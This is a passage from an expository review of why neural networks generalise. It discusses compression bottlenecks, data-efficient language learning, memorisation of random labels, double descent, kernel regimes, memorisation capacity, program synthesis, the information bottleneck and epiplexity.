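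| Task | Full network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million weights | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the weights generated for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance, so the generator had captured more than the right spread of weight sizes. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters played well from the start even when compressed about 3,500-fold. That is far short of 600,000-fold, but larger networks should allow more compression, because the smallest workable generator grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

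If the bottleneck kept what was general and discarded the rest, compressed weights should also help with new tasks, but the results were mixed. The compressed digit network seemed to rely on features resembling edge detectors, while the uncompressed one had features that looked more like individual digits. Yet networks learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly from the compressed digit weights than from random ones. Weights from the photograph task helped with photographs of house numbers, and the compressed weights did better than the originals when the researchers transferred only the first one or two layers. Transferring the last two layers slowed learning.

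An experiment with a simulated cheetah provided better evidence that compression discourages narrow solutions. Networks trained in the ordinary way often made the cheetah tumble or slide on its back, whereas the compressed networks made it run normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted faster. However, the compression in this experiment was only 4.9-fold.

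In the photograph task, compression improved the network's initial performance but did not speed up its later learning. Both loops used gradient descent, and the trained weights directly changed the generator, as if a parent's experience rewrote its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this is biologically unrealistic, but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. Their experiments show that short wiring rules for useful networks exist, but not that natural selection would find them. A short rule for building a network is also different from a rule for doing its task, since the finished network might still classify a digit by its similarity to other digits.

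*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to networks with memory. One task was to report whether the number of ones among the last n digits of a binary sequence was odd or even. Each time n increased, the network gained a copy of the same module, and a small generator supplied the connections between modules. The number of trained parameters stayed nearly constant as n grew, whereas training the connections directly required more parameters for each added module. With fewer than 60 neurons per module, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their connections better than directly trained ones.

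### How much language a child needs

The difference in how much data people and networks learn from is easiest to measure in language. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite evidence that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) gives an upper limit of 100 million. Large language models typically train on trillions of words, more than 20,000 times the 50 million figure. Followers of Chomsky take children's efficiency as a sign of innate constraints specific to language.

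The BabyLM challenge is an annual competition that tests what models can learn from realistic amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the standard limits of 10 million and 100 million words and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. A common test, BLiMP, uses 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The best model in Bazin and colleagues' comparison, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and the pooled judgement of 20 people scores 96 per cent.

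Models do much worse on the constructions central to Chomsky's argument. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. A learner relying on word order alone might move the first. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words scored barely above chance on forming questions, and that the larger amounts of text did not help.

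These results cannot settle whether children have innate grammar. As *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out, with so little data a model's behaviour depends mostly on its inductive bias. For example, GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, scored 81 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75 per cent after training on 100 million. The difference in design more than made up for having a tenth of the data, and it involved no built-in grammar.

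The comparison between models and children is also uneven. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules allow ten passes over the text and unlimited computation, so a model may process a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. But children see what people are talking about and get replies, which a word count doesn't measure. The kind of language used for training seems to make little difference to how models perform. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites work in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve the models' grammar. Bazin and colleagues infer that either children's inductive biases differ from the models' or children pick up something in their surroundings that the models cannot.

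The gap in data therefore shows that children have better-suited biases, richer information, or both, but not that the biases are specific to language or come from the genome. If a model without built-in grammar matched five-year-olds on the hard constructions after 50 million words, that would show that language-specific constraints are unnecessary. The failures so far show only that the designs researchers have tried are not enough.

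## If a network can memorise anything, why does it generalise?

Inductive bias matters when data are scarce, as in the BabyLM comparisons, and also when an overparameterised network has plenty of data, because many settings of its weights fit every training example but make different predictions on new cases. Researchers used to explain good generalisation by the limits that a network's design or regularisation placed on what it could fit. A 2016 experiment showed that commonly used networks had no such limits.

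### Random labels

The older explanation rests on a theorem that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out for philosophers. A class of functions has high capacity if it can fit almost any labelling of the data. If the capacity is finite and the training set is large enough, with high probability every function in the class has nearly the same error on the training data as on new cases. A learner restricted to such a class is therefore unlikely to fit its training data well but do badly on new cases.

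Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary image networks are restricted in this way. They replaced every training label for the CIFAR-10 photographs with a random one and trained the networks with the usual settings. The results below are for training without regularisation. Guessing would again be right 10 per cent of the time.

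| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 10% | 86% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 10% | 76% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10% | 52% |

Fitting the random labels took only a little longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could even fit labels to images of random noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95 per cent of about a million random labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, true or random, and test accuracy declined steadily as the share of random labels grew.

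Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is how well, on average, the best-fitting function in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. For a class that can fit any labels it is 1, the maximum, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about generalisation. Ordinary training found the fits to random labels in these experiments, so the older explanation cannot be defended by saying that training reaches only a small part of what a network can express. Regularisation is not enough to save that explanation either, since the Inception network reached 86 per cent test accuracy without it and 89 per cent with it.

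Hasson and colleagues attribute the difference between true and random labels to the stable structure of the world. This explains why no learner could generalise from random labels, but not why training on true labels finds a fit that generalises when fits that don't are also available. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training on random labels still aligns the network's weights with the main directions in which the images vary, which can speed up later learning on real labels.

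### Which exact fit training finds

A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single case with features (1, 1) and target 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this case exactly, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). For a new case with features (1, 0), the predictions from these three sets of weights are 2, 5 and 1.

Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) always ends at (1, 1), because the slope of the squared error is the same for both weights, so each step changes them equally until they add up to 2. Of all the exact fits, (1, 1) also has the smallest norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When any linear model has several exact fits, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, even though the loss has no term that favours a small norm. The result depends on the starting point, and training from (3, 0) would end at (2.5, −0.5). The fit with the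 smallest norm can also be wrong, as (1, 1) would be if only the first feature mattered in reality.

Now suppose the correct rule is to add the two features, and a second training case has features (1, 1.1). Its target should be 2.1, but a measurement error makes it 2.3. With two cases and two weights, only the weights (−1, 3) fit both cases exactly. The error of 0.2 in one target has moved each weight by 2 from its correct value of 1, and for a new case with features (2, 1) the model predicts 1 instead of 3.

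Adding a third feature fixes the problem. This feature is 1 for the second training case and 0 for the first and for nearly all new cases. Infinitely many sets of weights again fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm is about (0.99, 1.01, 0.20). The third weight accounts for the measurement error, and the prediction for the new case is 2.99.

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), by Belkin and colleagues, describes the same pattern in many kinds of model and calls it double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, usually peaking when the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. Beyond that size the error falls again, because a larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, and the smallest norm among those fits can be lower. Physicists had described the effect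 by 1989, before deep learning.

Researchers call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite an analysis by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin that splits the fitted function into a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise. In the example above, the third weight is the spiky part, and it is harmless only because its feature is almost always 0 in new cases.

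Local averaging can give the same result. Suppose a learner averages the labels of nearby examples, weighted by 1/distance², so it reproduces the label of every training example exactly. A new case lies at distance 1 from nine examples labelled +1, and at distance r from a tenth that someone mislabelled −1. The learner predicts −1 only if 1/r² is more than 9, so r must be less than a third. In ten dimensions, a ball with a third of the radius has about 1/59,000 of the volume, so few new cases will be that close. The direct-fit account describes prediction as this kind of local averaging, and the example shows that a learner can fit errors exactly without spoiling its predictions elsewhere.

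### Kernel machines and learned features

In the single-case example, the final weights (1, 1) are the same as the training case's features. This is because each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights. A linear model that starts from zero therefore predicts with a weighted sum over its training examples, in which each example xᵢ counts according to its product with the new case x. A kernel machine replaces this product with another measure of similarity, K, which someone chooses before training:

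f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Training sets only the numbers aᵢ. A neural network behaves this way if its hidden layers are extremely wide and have fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the output weights. It can also behave approximately this way when training adjusts all the weights, if each weight moves so little that the hidden features hardly change.

In the other regime, called feature learning, training changes the hidden features substantially. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes this as learning the measure of similarity itself. For example, photographs of two different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to estimate the angle can learn to represent them similarly. It can then estimate an angle of 60 degrees after training only on quite different angles.

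The kernel regime is a mathematical version of the direct-fit account, and nobody can adjust its measure of closeness afterwards to explain the errors. Feature learning suits the structure-learning account better, because a network needs it to find coordinates such as the circle in modular addition. It does not prove that account, since the network may then interpolate in those coordinates. A kernel machine's calculation can be both a comparison with stored examples and a compact rule. The weights (1, 1), for example, are a copy of one training example, but they also implement the rule "add the two features", which works for numbers of any size.

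Practical image networks seem to learn features. Wilson thinks this is largely what sets neural networks apart, and points to deep networks' wide lead over other methods on ImageNet in 2012. But kernel methods can also learn their measure of similarity, and a network may not stay in one regime. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) lists a shift during training from nearly fixed features to learned ones as one explanation of delayed generalisation. The theory is much more complete for fixed features, so the networks people mostly use are not the best understood.

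### Soft preferences for simple solutions

Wilson argues that benign overfitting and double descent are neither mysterious nor peculiar to neural networks. A learner needs only a soft inductive bias, which leaves every solution available but favours some over others. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150. Training minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty

Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

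so the coefficient wⱼ of a high power costs more than that of a low one. If the points lie on a line, the polynomial fits a line. If they are pure noise, it uses the high powers to fit them anyway. The polynomial can therefore memorise noise and still generalise from orderly data, as Zhang and colleagues' networks do.

Wilson also disputes that generalisation theory had failed. For a countable set of possible functions, an old theorem bounds the error R(h) of a function h on new cases by its error R̂(h) on n training examples plus another term:

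R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

Here errors lie between 0 and 1, P(h) is the weight we give h before seeing the data, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound has no term for the capacity of the whole class.

Whether the bound is useful depends on P. For the small Inception network with one-bit weights, 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 3.4 if P gives every setting of the weights the same probability. That bound is useless because no error can exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 requires P(h) to be at least 2⁻¹⁴³⁸, so P must give the trained network vastly more probability than most others. Wilson uses a P that favours functions with short descriptions, and cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters.

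The source of the preference is less clear. The least-norm example suggests gradient descent. Wilson thinks the main source is the network itself, because far more of its possible weight settings generalise well than overfit. The best evidence for this view is an experiment that drew weights at random until some fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones, though this method would be far too slow for large networks.

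Sterkenburg and colleagues object that Wilson and others use "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theorem. The theorem concerns the capacity of a class of functions, whereas Wilson and others appeal to the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it. Counting parameters doesn't help, because the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but can fit arbitrary labels on sets of points of any size. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to generalisation without further assumptions. Bounds like Wilson's are informative only if P favours the functions that fit the data, which is an assumption about the world.

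Wilson cites evidence for that assumption, including work in which neural networks favour short descriptions and real data tend to have them, and in which even image networks have biases suited to tabular data. But Sterkenburg and colleagues cite other work that found the usual ReLU networks nearly ideal for classifying images and poorly suited to tabular data. Wilson's argument shows that a network can fit its data exactly and still generalise. Why the preference for short descriptions suits so many real problems remains an empirical question.

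Appealing to simplicity also does not settle the choice between the direct-fit and structure-learning accounts, because Belkin and Wilson define it differently. Belkin recommends choosing the smoothest function that fits the data, while Wilson favours the one with the shortest description. For addition modulo 113, with the inputs placed on the number line, the smoothest surface is wrong near the drop from 112 to 0, but a short program gets every pair right.

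### Rules and facts in one network

Benign overfitting treats the memorised errors as harmless clutter. Farné and colleagues designed their Rules-and-Facts model for cases in which the exceptions are worth remembering, like irregular verbs. In this model, a fixed formula labels most inputs and a coin flip labels a fraction ε. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the formula is

y = sign(w⋆·x/√d)

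where w⋆ is a hidden list of weights. For the learner, this is the same as a rule with noisy labels. What differs is the scoring, which counts a memorisation error on the coin-flip labels as well as a generalisation error on new inputs. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

The learner minimises its training loss plus a penalty on large weights, whose strength is λ. A purely linear learner cannot do both tasks well at any λ, because the weights that express the rule do not encode the coin flips. A kernel machine can do both. Two different random inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so only two properties of the kernel matter. The first, μ₁², is how strongly the kernel responds to slight similarities between different inputs. The learner needs this response to find the rule. The second, μ⋆², is the extra similarity that an input has to itself. It lets the learner store one label without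 disturbing the others, much as the third feature did in the earlier example.

For a squared-error loss, Farné and colleagues derived the penalty that gives the lowest generalisation error:

λ_best = max{μ₁²[π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1] − μ⋆², 0}

With a tenth of the labels random, the square bracket is about 0.94. If μ⋆² is 0.94 times μ₁², the best penalty is vanishingly small, and the learner memorises every fact while learning the rule as well as any of these kernels can. If μ⋆² is smaller, as it is for the kernel that corresponds to ReLU units, learning the rule best requires a larger penalty, which prevents the learner from memorising some facts. If μ⋆² is larger, the learner memorises every fact but learns the rule less accurately. The best λ falls by exactly as much as μ⋆² rises, so the capacity for memorising facts partly replaces the penalty.

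With twice as many rule-labelled examples as dimensions, the best of these learners has a generalisation error of 0.208, close to an ideal learner's 0.201. But the ideal learner improves faster with more data. It needs twice as much data to halve its error, whereas a kernel machine needs about four times as much. Farné and colleagues do not know whether any network could match the ideal rate while also remembering the facts.

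They then built a version from CIFAR-10 in which cats were labelled +1 and dogs −1, and the 6,144 training images included 1,228 cars with random labels. They trained networks with two and four layers, froze the learned features, and refitted only the final linear readout with different penalties. With random, untrained features, the readout that best classified new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. Features learned by the two-layer network reduced this trade-off. With features learned by the four-layer network, the readout that best classified new cats and dogs also got every car label right.

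Farné and colleagues do not attribute the difference to depth alone. The photographs also make the task easier in one respect, because the facts are all about cars and the rule applies only to cats and dogs. A network that learns to separate cars from animals can store the car labels without affecting how it classifies cats and dogs. In the mathematical version, nothing about an input shows whether its label is a fact or follows the rule.

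### How much a language model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small language models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits they needed to encode the strings when they used each model's predictions. As the training set grew, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the parameters' precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

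Other methods give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, found about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographical facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the likely range, but Song and Ye measured only 0.785 for small transformers learning random labels. These figures measure what networks stored under particular training procedures, so they are lower limits on what a network could hold.

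Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity grows in proportion to size. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn N random facts perfectly within 40,000 passes over the data, with N between 45 and 49,920. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of N. However, the model also has a table with a row of numbers for every entity and relation, and this table grew with the number of facts. A weight cannot hold more bits than the computer uses to store it, so most of the added information must eventually go into the table. The limit on bits per parameter therefore still applies to the model as a whole. Basareh and colleagues also found that transformers could store more facts when the facts had some regularity, such as relations that hold in both directions.

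By any of these estimates, memorising CIFAR-10 is easy. Random labels for its 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each parameter of the small Inception network. Large language models, by contrast, are trained on far more data than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of the size of its training text.

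A model in this position cannot memorise most of its training text, so exact fitting is not the puzzle it is for image networks. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on real text, models began to generalise once the data exceeded their capacity. One explanation they suggest is that a full model has to save space by using the same information for many examples. But models can also generalise when they have space to spare. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, and some generalised without first memorising the training answers, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to do so. This happened mostly in models that took longer to fit an equal amount of random data than to learn division.

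## Is learning a form of compression?

A language model that has filled its capacity may have to use the same information for many examples, which is also how a file compressor saves space. Some researchers think that learning in general works this way, and that a network generalises because it has found a short description of its data. Whether this supports the structure-learning account depends on what the description contains.

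### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

Here U is a fixed computer and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A different computer or programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No program can calculate K for all data, so in practice we have only upper limits, set by the shortest programs anyone has found.

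The full table of answers for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, at about 6.8 bits (log₂113) per answer. The 58-character Python program `print([(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)])` prints the same answers and takes only 464 bits, at eight bits per character. If the answers were random, almost certainly no program that short could print them, because there are far more possible tables than short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more.

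Real data usually mix regularity with noise, and a two-part code handles both. It describes the data x with a model H and then adds whatever the model leaves open:

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x|H)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to write down the data given the model. Suppose 128 of the 12,769 answers are wrong. With the rule as the model, each error takes about 20.5 bits to record, 13.6 to identify the pair and 6.8 to record the wrong answer. The two terms total about 3,100 bits, still far fewer than the table needs.

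Training a language model shortens the second term. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8, we need three bits to record that word, and the usual loss that training lowers is the average of this quantity. The loss does not include the first term, the number of bits needed to describe the model, so a preference for short models must come from somewhere else, such as the inductive biases that Wilson describes.

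Compression favours a rule over a list only where the data follow the rule. If the data contain many recurring exceptions, such as irregular verbs, the shortest total description includes a long list of them in the model.

### Deep learning as a search for programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that gives more weight to shorter programs. His method, Solomonoff induction, takes every program that reproduces the data so far, weights each by 2^(−length), with length in bits, and predicts by a weighted vote. In the addition task, a program that follows the rule but gives one particular wrong answer for an unseen pair is about 20 bits longer than the program for the rule alone, so it gets about a millionth of the weight. On any sequence, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most an amount that depends on the length of that predictor's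 program. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and even approximate versions take exponential time or longer.

According to the program-synthesis hypothesis, deep learning does something similar with a practical amount of computation. A program here is a procedure built from simple steps, each of which uses only a few inputs and may work on continuous numbers. On this view, gradient descent tends to arrive at short programs that explain the data, without going through a list of candidates. The idea is widespread among researchers at leading AI companies and is a strong version of the structure-learning account.

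The most direct evidence comes from networks whose workings researchers have traced. For example, a small network adds modulo 113 using angles on a circle, and an image network detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The hypothesis also fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because a network can find a short explanation for true labels but can only store random ones.

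Another argument concerns the number of parameters. A theorem from 1989 shows that approximating arbitrary smooth functions of d inputs to within an error ε takes a number of parameters that grows like

ε^(−d/r)

where r measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1, r = 2 and 100 inputs, this comes to 10⁵⁰. Photographs have many more inputs than that, yet networks of ordinary size can classify them, so the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary. Proponents of program synthesis infer that real tasks break down into simple steps. They point to proofs that some functions built up step by step need exponentially more units in a shallow network than in a deep one. But the direct-fit account has its own explanation, which is that natural data vary in only a few ways. With the eight dimensions that Bonnasse-Gahot found sufficient for small image collections, the same formula gives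 10⁴.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the preference for simplicity more directly in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to a list of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and almost all are complicated, because each extra bit of description allows about twice as many functions. A learner with only a weak preference for simple functions would therefore usually learn a complicated one. Mingard and colleagues estimated how likely an untrained network is to express each function, and combined this with how well each function fits the data. The combined estimate accurately predicted which functions networks learned through ordinary training. They conclude that the built-in preference for simple functions is strong enough to offset the much larger number of complicated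 ones.

This supports Wilson's view that the preference comes mainly from the network and only secondarily from gradient descent. But it concerns only the simplicity of the function a network computes, while the program-synthesis hypothesis is also about how the network computes it. For example, a full table and a trigonometric procedure are different programs even though they give the same answers for all 12,769 pairs.

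Proponents concede that they cannot yet say what counts as a program in a network. Weights vary continuously, so a network can change gradually from using one procedure to using another, with no point that marks the switch. Some hope to address this using the fact that many changes to the weights don't affect the output. For example, a network with units that never respond is effectively a smaller network, so its effective size can vary even though its number of weights is fixed. Proponents also have no general explanation of why gradient descent, which uses only the local slope of the loss, would find short programs when every known direct search method is impractically slow. The penalty on large weights helps explain this in the modular-addition network, but it is unclear how far that explanation extends.

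Critics object that deep learning does not search over programs of different lengths. They say it adjusts the numbers in a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, so theories about program length do not apply. Proponents could answer by appealing to effective size, but they lack a definition of it. Other critics say that "program synthesis" is just a new name for fitting functions, because every program computes a function. Proponents reply that most fitting methods, such as polynomial regression, search only a narrow class of functions chosen in advance, whereas networks can express almost any efficient procedure. Some proponents hope that the mathematics of singular learning theory will make the hypothesis precise, but critics describe a learner that meets all the theory's assumptions and still generalises badly.

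Researchers have so far found no clean program in most large networks. Proponents suggest that researchers may be looking at the wrong level, and cite a study in which the methods of neuroscience failed to reveal how a chip running Atari games worked. The comparison is fair, because the chip was running programs. But if every failure to find a program can be blamed on poor tools, only successes count as evidence, and most of those come from small networks or simple tasks.

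### The information bottleneck

A two-part code preserves all the data, down to the noise. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed a form of compression that keeps only what is useful for a particular question. Their information bottleneck looks for a representation T of the input X that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

where Y is the answer to the question. I(X;T) is the mutual information between X and T, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The number β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth. For handwritten digits, a representation needs log₂10, or about 3.3, bits to identify the digit. If it also records the slant and thickness of the strokes, I(X;T) goes up but I(T;Y) does not, so the best representation leaves them out.

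In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks do this without being instructed to. The hidden layers first gained information about both the input and the answer in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that this loss explains why deep networks generalise, and that it comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the training data.

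In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) concluded that none of these claims holds in general. They repeated the experiment, in which a small network sorts 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes, and found the same compression phase. The original network used tanh units, whose activity always lies between −1 and 1, but when they switched to ReLU units, information about the input only increased. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference.

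The explanation is how researchers measure the information. In a network that adds no noise, a continuous activity generally carries infinite information about a continuous input. To get a finite number, researchers divide the range of activity into bins, 30 of them in the original study, and record only which bin each activity falls into. As a tanh unit's weights grow from small values, its activities first spread over more bins. Once the weights are very large, nearly every activity is close to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall into two bins and the measured information drops to about one bit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive activities keep spreading out as the weights grow. The measured information also depends on which bins the researchers choose, and the bins are not part of the network.

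Saxe and colleagues found just as much compression when they computed each training step from all the data instead of a random sample, which rules out the randomness of the samples as the main cause. They also found that networks could generalise without compressing and compress without generalising. In another experiment, where only some inputs were relevant to the task, the hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant inputs while it was learning the relevant ones, and its total information about the input could still rise.

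Later studies disagree about how common compression is. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites work that found compression with ReLU units when the task mixed relevant and irrelevant information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulates the theory and reports compression phases with five activation functions. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the second phase as a shift from memorisation to abstraction. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) suggests that this phase may be an artefact of the activation function and warns that the usual estimates of mutual information are unreliable.

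Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem of infinite information by using hidden units that are either on or off, but the estimates still work only for very small layers. A layer of 20 such units has about a million possible patterns, so 10,000 test images may nearly all produce different ones, and the estimate then reflects only the number of images. The limit for 10,000 images is about ten units. They trained 375 networks within this limit and found some compression on all four of their datasets, usually by at least a quarter. In one network trained on digits, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits, so it had mostly settled into one pattern per digit, much as the theory predicts.

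However, compression did not reliably go with better generalisation. For one network design trained on digits, the correlation between accuracy and the information kept about the input was −0.76, so networks that compressed more tended to be more accurate. For another design trained on pictures of clothing, the correlation was +0.86, so networks that compressed more tended to be less accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a representation can shrink by losing useful information as well as irrelevant detail. The bottleneck remains a useful definition of a good representation for a given question, but the evidence does not support a separate compression phase as the general reason networks generalise.

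### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* how much there is to learn from a dataset. Entropy, the standard measure of information, is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity separates structure from noise. Animal photographs with randomly shuffled pixels are high in both, but there is almost nothing in them to learn.

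Both measures also ignore the time a computation takes. A pseudorandom generator can turn a 256-bit secret key into a million bits that no practical test can tell from random ones. The entropy of the output is still 256 bits, because someone with unlimited time could try every key. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, and both the rules and the training method fit in a short program. By the standard measures it therefore gained almost no information, although its weights take up megabytes and it plays better than any human.

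Finzi and colleagues therefore use a two-part code with a time limit. Among all programs P that can assign a probability to the data X within a time T, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E stands for the average over possible datasets. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited time can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it. For the pseudorandom generator, they prove that the time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero.

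Nobody can search all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 to 3 bits per word over a million words and then stays at 3, the area is ½ × 7 × 1,000,000, or 3.5 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. This estimate is not a strict bound. A more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a second network through the same training, and takes 2 to 10 times as long. It usually gives figures several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets the same way.

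Cellular automata provide a clear test. Each is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own state and its two neighbours' states. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps. The results differed greatly between rules, even though the rules are about equally short.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
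|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats regularly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Very high | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High |

The order of the data matters too. In one experiment, some models were trained on chess games with the moves before the final position, and others with the position first. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and this order gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the position-first models were much better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. Among natural data, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was random, mostly the exact values of pixels.

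The most surprising claim is that a learner with limited time can extract more structure than the program that generated the data contains. The extra structure can come from inference. The writer of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out from the clues. In a simpler version, models received a table of the probabilities with which each of eight symbols follows another, and then had to predict a sequence of 512 symbols. When some rows of the table were missing, the models learned to use the rows they had and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, which the generating program did not do. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when all or none were.

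Limited computing time is another source. A learner that cannot run rule 54 step by step has to find shortcuts, such as recognising patterns that travel along the row and learning what happens when they collide. In the experiment, epiplexity first rose with computing power as the models learned more of these shortcuts. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, probably because it had learned the short rule itself, and epiplexity dropped sharply.

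Finzi and colleagues think this extra structure can probably grow without limit, but they have not proved it. Their proof that high-epiplexity data exist relies on a standard assumption from cryptography and guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the size of the data. The experiments nevertheless complicate the structure-learning account. A network might learn compact and useful variables, such as moving patterns, that appear nowhere in the rule behind its data, so it could have learned structure even if researchers cannot find that rule in it. High epiplexity is also not evidence against direct fit, because it measures the length of the best program, and a long program may consist largely of stored facts or conventions.

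### Compression and human categories

Abstraction means ignoring some differences, and a good compressor may not ignore the same ones people do. The slant of a handwritten digit is irrelevant to which digit it is, but it helps to predict the pixels, so a program that compresses the images should represent it. The information bottleneck would discard slant, but only because someone has specified the digit as the information to keep.

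*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people on how they categorize 1,049 items. The items came from psychology experiments of the 1970s and belonged to 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The researchers grouped each model's word representations by similarity. In each model's best layer, the groups matched the human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as models 100 times its size.

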